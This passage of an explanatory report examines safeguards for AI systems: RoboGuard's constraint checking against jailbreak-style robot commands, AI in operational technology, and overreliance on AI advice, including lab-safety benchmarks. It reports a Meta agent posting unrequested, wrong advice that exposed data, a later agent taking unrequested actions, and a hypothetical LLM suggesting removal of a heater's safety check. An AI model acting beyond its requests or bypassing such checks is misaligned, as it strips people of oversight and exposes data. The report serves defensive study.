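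A language model controls such a robot by writing a plan, which is a list of function calls such as `goto(corridor)`. Before the robot starts work, its owner gives RoboGuard a description of the available functions and a few general rules. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While operating, the robot uses its cameras and laser scanner to build a map that lists the regions it can enter, the paths between them and the objects it has seen.

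RoboGuard gives the rules and the current map to a language model, separate from the one that plans. Suppose the map shows a chemical spill in the loading bay. The model reasons through each rule in turn and writes a constraint such as this:

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto(loading bay)}$$

RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and" and converts them into a finite automaton, the kind of network of states that PackMonitor uses for package names. It then goes through the plan one action at a time:

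| Planned action | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| `goto(corridor)` | Safe |
| `goto(loading_bay)` | Violated |
| `inspect(shelf)` | Violated |

Once a plan sends the robot into the loading bay, no later action can make the plan safe again. If the automaton ends in a safe state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the whole plan and returns only the safety constraints. No step of this check depends on a language model, so a plan that breaks the constraints can't pass, however persuasive the planner's output is.

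Unlike the classifier in Claude Code, the model that writes the constraints never receives the user's request. This protects RoboGuard from manipulation, but it also means RoboGuard can't detect that the robot is about to inspect the wrong room if that room is safe.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o, both as the planner and as the writer of the constraints. They used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, in ten wordings each and in three kinds of simulated surroundings. They also ran a smaller test on a real wheeled robot. The figures for harmful requests are the shares of unsafe plans that went ahead:

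| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain words, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests designed to get past the planner's training, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same kind of request, real robot | 100% | 0% |
| Safe tasks completed, simulation and real robot | 100% | 100% |

The planner refused nearly all harmful requests that were plainly worded, so the large fall comes from deliberate attempts to make the robot do harm. Prompts written with full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state still succeeded 5.2% of the time. The researchers chose these conditions as a worst case and did not separately measure how many of a planner's accidental errors RoboGuard would catch. It should also block errors that break a constraint, because the automaton treats a plan the same way whatever led to it.

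RoboGuard had no failures on the 35 harmful requests given to the real robot. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, so this result doesn't show that it works better on a real robot than in simulation. The researchers think their simulated scenes were harder. Ten safe tasks are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

The failures came from missing or wrong constraints. In some scenes, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building simulations, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through when the model reasoned in text before writing the constraints, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. With more random token selection, the rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, while the rate with reasoning stayed at 4.3%.

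RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one physical test, the user asked the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. When the robot's cameras detected someone, the person was added to the map, and RoboGuard wrote a constraint and stopped the robot from approaching. If the cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no such constraint to check the plan against. A stuck sensor in the tank exposes the same weakness, but recognising a person in a cluttered room is much harder than detecting water.

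Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the temporal logic they used may also be unsuitable where safety depends on a robot's physical dynamics. A constraint on which regions the robot may enter doesn't cover how fast it turns a corner or how long it needs to brake.

### Guidance for plants that use AI

Computers that control physical equipment are known as operational technology. On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance says AI can make infrastructure more efficient and improve decisions, but also brings significant risks that owners and operators have to manage, such as process models that drift over time and bypasses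 of safety processes.

A proof that a control program is safe can stop applying as the equipment drifts, even if the program stays the same. Suppose a model checker has shown that a tank can't overflow, assuming that its valve closes within two seconds. If the valve wears and takes four seconds to close, the proof is still valid under its assumption but no longer applies to the real plant. Operators therefore have to keep measuring the quantities that a proof makes assumptions about, and repeat the check when those quantities change.

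A change that bypasses a safety check can look like an improvement. If an operator complains that the heater keeps switching off, a language model might suggest removing `OR empty` from the last line of the program. The heater would stay on, as the operator asked. Running the model checker again would expose the fault, if the rule about the empty tank is stored somewhere the language model can't edit.

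Engineers can also protect the heater without relying on the program, by wiring a level switch into its power supply so that the current stops when the tank runs dry. The PLC then cannot turn the heater on in an empty tank, whether a person or a language model wrote its program. The switch can also fail, and because it rarely acts, nobody will notice the failure unless someone tests it regularly.

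## Wrong advice followed by an engineer at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted wrong advice on an internal forum. An employee followed it, which exposed sensitive data to engineers who had no permission to see it. A level switch cuts a heater's power regardless of who wrote the control program, but many jobs have no such device. In those jobs, the last check is the person who decides whether to follow an instruction.

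The Information first reported the incident, based on internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on a forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent analysed the question and posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question took the recommended step, which led to some engineers gaining access to systems they shouldn't have seen. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted nearly two hours and that Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level.

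Meta has confirmed only part of this account:

| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The incident happened, and nobody mishandled user data | Meta's spokesperson |
| The agent answered a question and took no other action | Meta's spokesperson |
| The agent posted without the engineer's approval | Internal communications |
| Other, unspecified problems contributed to the breach | Meta's internal report |
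| There is no evidence that anyone exploited the access | An unnamed source, according to Engadget, or Meta's spokesperson, according to The Decoder |

The technical content of the advice is not public. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, reports only that it contained "inaccurate information", so nobody outside Meta can tell whether it named a nonexistent setting, relied on a wrong account of the system's state or included a step that would have been right elsewhere. The other, unspecified problems may have mattered as much as the advice.

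Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. The post carried a disclaimer, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Meta also said that a human could have given bad advice.

Amazon had a similar case the same month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon hasn't said which incident it was. The company also denied that AI was the cause, and said its own systems had let one team's error spread further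 than it should have. This diagnosis is more useful than Meta's because engineers can change a system more easily than they can ensure that every colleague knows better.

### Why checks on the agent's commands don't help

The agent's only reported action at Meta was to post text. A command checker such as CARE would have received, at most, a request to post to the forum. A sandbox that let the agent reach the forum would also have let it post the message. Least privilege for the agent would not have helped either, because the step that exposed the data ran with the employee's access rights, not the agent's.

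An approval classifier like the one in Claude Code might have blocked the agent's post, since the engineer had asked for an analysis and not for a public answer. But it would not have blocked the post because the advice was wrong. If the engineer had found the answer plausible and pasted it into the forum, the classifier would have had nothing to block, and the same data could have been exposed. The wrong advice was therefore a more important fault than the unrequested post, which is what headlines about a "rogue" agent describe.

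### Whether people notice that advice is wrong

Meta's reply assumes that someone who knows an answer comes from a bot will check it. Experiments give little support for this.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how this record affected trust. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

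| How often the model persuaded people | Helpful model | Unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct answer shown afterwards | 67% | 21% |
| Without it | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a consistently wrong model only when they got feedback. Even then, their trust started high and fell only as they found errors.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. An engineer should know more about the company's systems than these students knew about physics, so the percentages don't apply to Meta. The finding about feedback is more relevant. A command with an invented option fails at once, so the user learns something about the model's reliability. But a change that gives too many people access to data usually appears to work, because the person who needed access gets it and sees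 no sign that others did too.

The same study is relevant to Meta's point about human advice. In an experiment comparing the two, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and other people 65% of the time. The human advisers were fellow participants, not experienced colleagues, so engineers may trust their colleagues more. Still, the result suggests that the same wrong answer could be more dangerous coming from a model than from a person.

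Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made decisions about tutoring with labels suggested by an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions, so the wrong labels caused some of the mistakes.

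Wrong advice does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 12.7), so there was no clear effect in either direction. The researchers call this overreliance, but it is weaker evidence than the tutoring experiment, because advice can fail to help people without misleading them. Showing two answers may also have reminded people that the model could be wrong.

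### Warnings, stated uncertainty and sources

The disclaimer on the Meta post was a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI, and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. A notice that appears on every answer gives the reader no reason to check a particular one. The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, since a person can doubt an answer and still use it. In one experiment, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

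More specific information seems to work better. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task, though Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited. A company whose engineers have kept a record of its internal agent's mistakes could, for example, tell users that the agent often gets permission settings wrong.

Stated uncertainty can help only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. The review cites research that matched a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right. Software can also highlight the words the model was least confident about. This has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but the reviewers think organisations are unlikely to adopt it. The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticised has also given developers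 little incentive to make models express doubt.

There is better evidence for citing sources, which makes answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when answers came with sources, people agreed less often with wrong ones and more often with right ones. They still agreed with 68.2% of the wrong answers that had sources. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which is a risk if nobody opens them. Explanations without sources are worse. Blanchard and colleagues report that such explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

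More detail can have the same effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of displaying advice from an AI that was correct in 75% of trials. Participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice with one display and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode was lower with the second display, at 35.4% compared with 43.8%. The second display made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

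Out of 100 pieces of advice, the change means following about seven more correct ones and two more wrong ones. That is a good trade for film recommendations, but for instructions that can expose a company's data, it is a bad trade if following a wrong step does more than about three and a half times as much harm as following a right one does good.

### Checks that could have applied at Meta

Requiring approval before posting would have kept the answer off the forum until the engineer had read it, and should be standard for any agent that writes to other people under someone's direction. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported in November that a later Meta agent had also taken actions nobody requested, leading employees to worry that it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

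But approval is a weak check on the advice itself. An engineer who asks an agent to analyse a question may not know the answer, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even an obviously dangerous command.

A link to the official documentation would have let the employee compare the recommended step with the company's own instructions. But in Amazon's case, a link to the outdated wiki would have led the engineer to a page that supported the wrong advice. The link would have helped only if the page also showed the date of its last review and the engineer had checked it.

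Trying the step in a test environment avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the text, but the trial has to include the right test. Since the actual advice is unknown, take an invented case. A nightly report fails because it can't read a table of customer data, and an agent advises giving read access to the group `all-engineers`. Someone tries this on a copy of the system:

| Test | Desired result | Actual result |
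|---|---|---|
| The report reads the table | Allowed | Allowed |
| An engineer on another team reads the table | Refused | Allowed |

Most people would test the advice by checking whether it solved their problem, and it would pass. To find the fault, they would have to try something that should fail, such as reading the table from an account that shouldn't have access. A program could check for this automatically by listing everyone who can read the table before and after the change. If the list grows from 12 people to 5,000, the program can stop the change without any information about the advice.

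The same comparison can run on the live system as an access control. The service that stores the data could block a new group's access until the data's owner approves it, whether the request comes from an agent, a script or a senior engineer. Someone has to decide in advance which data needs this protection, but the owner probably knows who should have access.

This differs from extra review for work done with AI. Fortune (2026) reported a plan at Amazon for senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, though Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements. Such a rule depends on people declaring that AI helped them, and it is unclear whether following advice from a forum would count as AI assistance. Roytburg also reports that Amazon's internal documents mention "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping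 site. If that friction depends on what a change affects, it would apply to changes based on bad advice from any source.

Prevention matters more here than it did at PocketOS, because an exposure can only be partly undone. Railway could restore PocketOS's deleted database. Meta could withdraw the access after two hours, but no one can make people forget what they have read or be sure of finding every copy. Access logs can at least show who opened the data.

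### Laboratory procedures

People carry out some instructions by hand, with no access controls to block a mistake and no logs to record it. For example, a chemist dilutes concentrated sulphuric acid by slowly adding it to water. Adding the water to the acid instead can make the mixture boil and spray. As with the two log-file commands, the only mistake is the order.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models know such hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules. The questions cover dangerous substances, equipment, emergencies and responsibilities. GPT-4o did best, with 84.96% on the project's leaderboard and 86.27% in its summary. Students with laboratory safety training averaged 65.52% on a sample of 100 questions, and the best scored 83%.

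The leaderboard covers models from 2024, so current ones probably do better. The comparison with students also makes the models look like better advisers than they are, because a multiple-choice question contains the right answer and shows that there is a hazard to consider. A chemist who asks for a procedure may not mention the detail that makes it dangerous.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to that situation. It contains 756 questions from real laboratory work in organic synthesis and materials science. Each question includes evidence, such as a photograph or an instrument reading, and asks what is happening, what might have caused it or what to do next. Two models graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 3 against criteria written by experts. Human experts who regraded a sample of one model's answers gave very similar average scores.

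Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the eight models tested, at 45.8%. That does not mean it got 45.8% of the questions right. It earned an average of about 1.4 points out of 3. Five undergraduates and five people at PhD level also answered 100 of the synthesis questions:

| Who answered | Average score on the 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% |
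| PhD participants | 45.9% |

Each group had only five people, so the gap between the best models and the PhD participants is too small to mean much. The gap between the models and the undergraduates matters more for safety, because students are likely to ask for advice and would have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

The leading models' most common errors were misreading the evidence and recommending something that didn't fit it. When the researchers swapped in pictures from other questions, the models still averaged 19.3%, about half their usual 37.5%. An answer can therefore sound reasonable for a general kind of experiment without describing the actual one.

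LabOPBench covers laboratory judgement in general, and many of its wrong answers would waste a sample without hurting anyone, so its scores don't measure how often wrong advice would cause an accident. It also predates tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on these questions. The PhD participants lost more than half the points too, so a trained colleague's review of a model's procedure is worthwhile but will still miss some errors.
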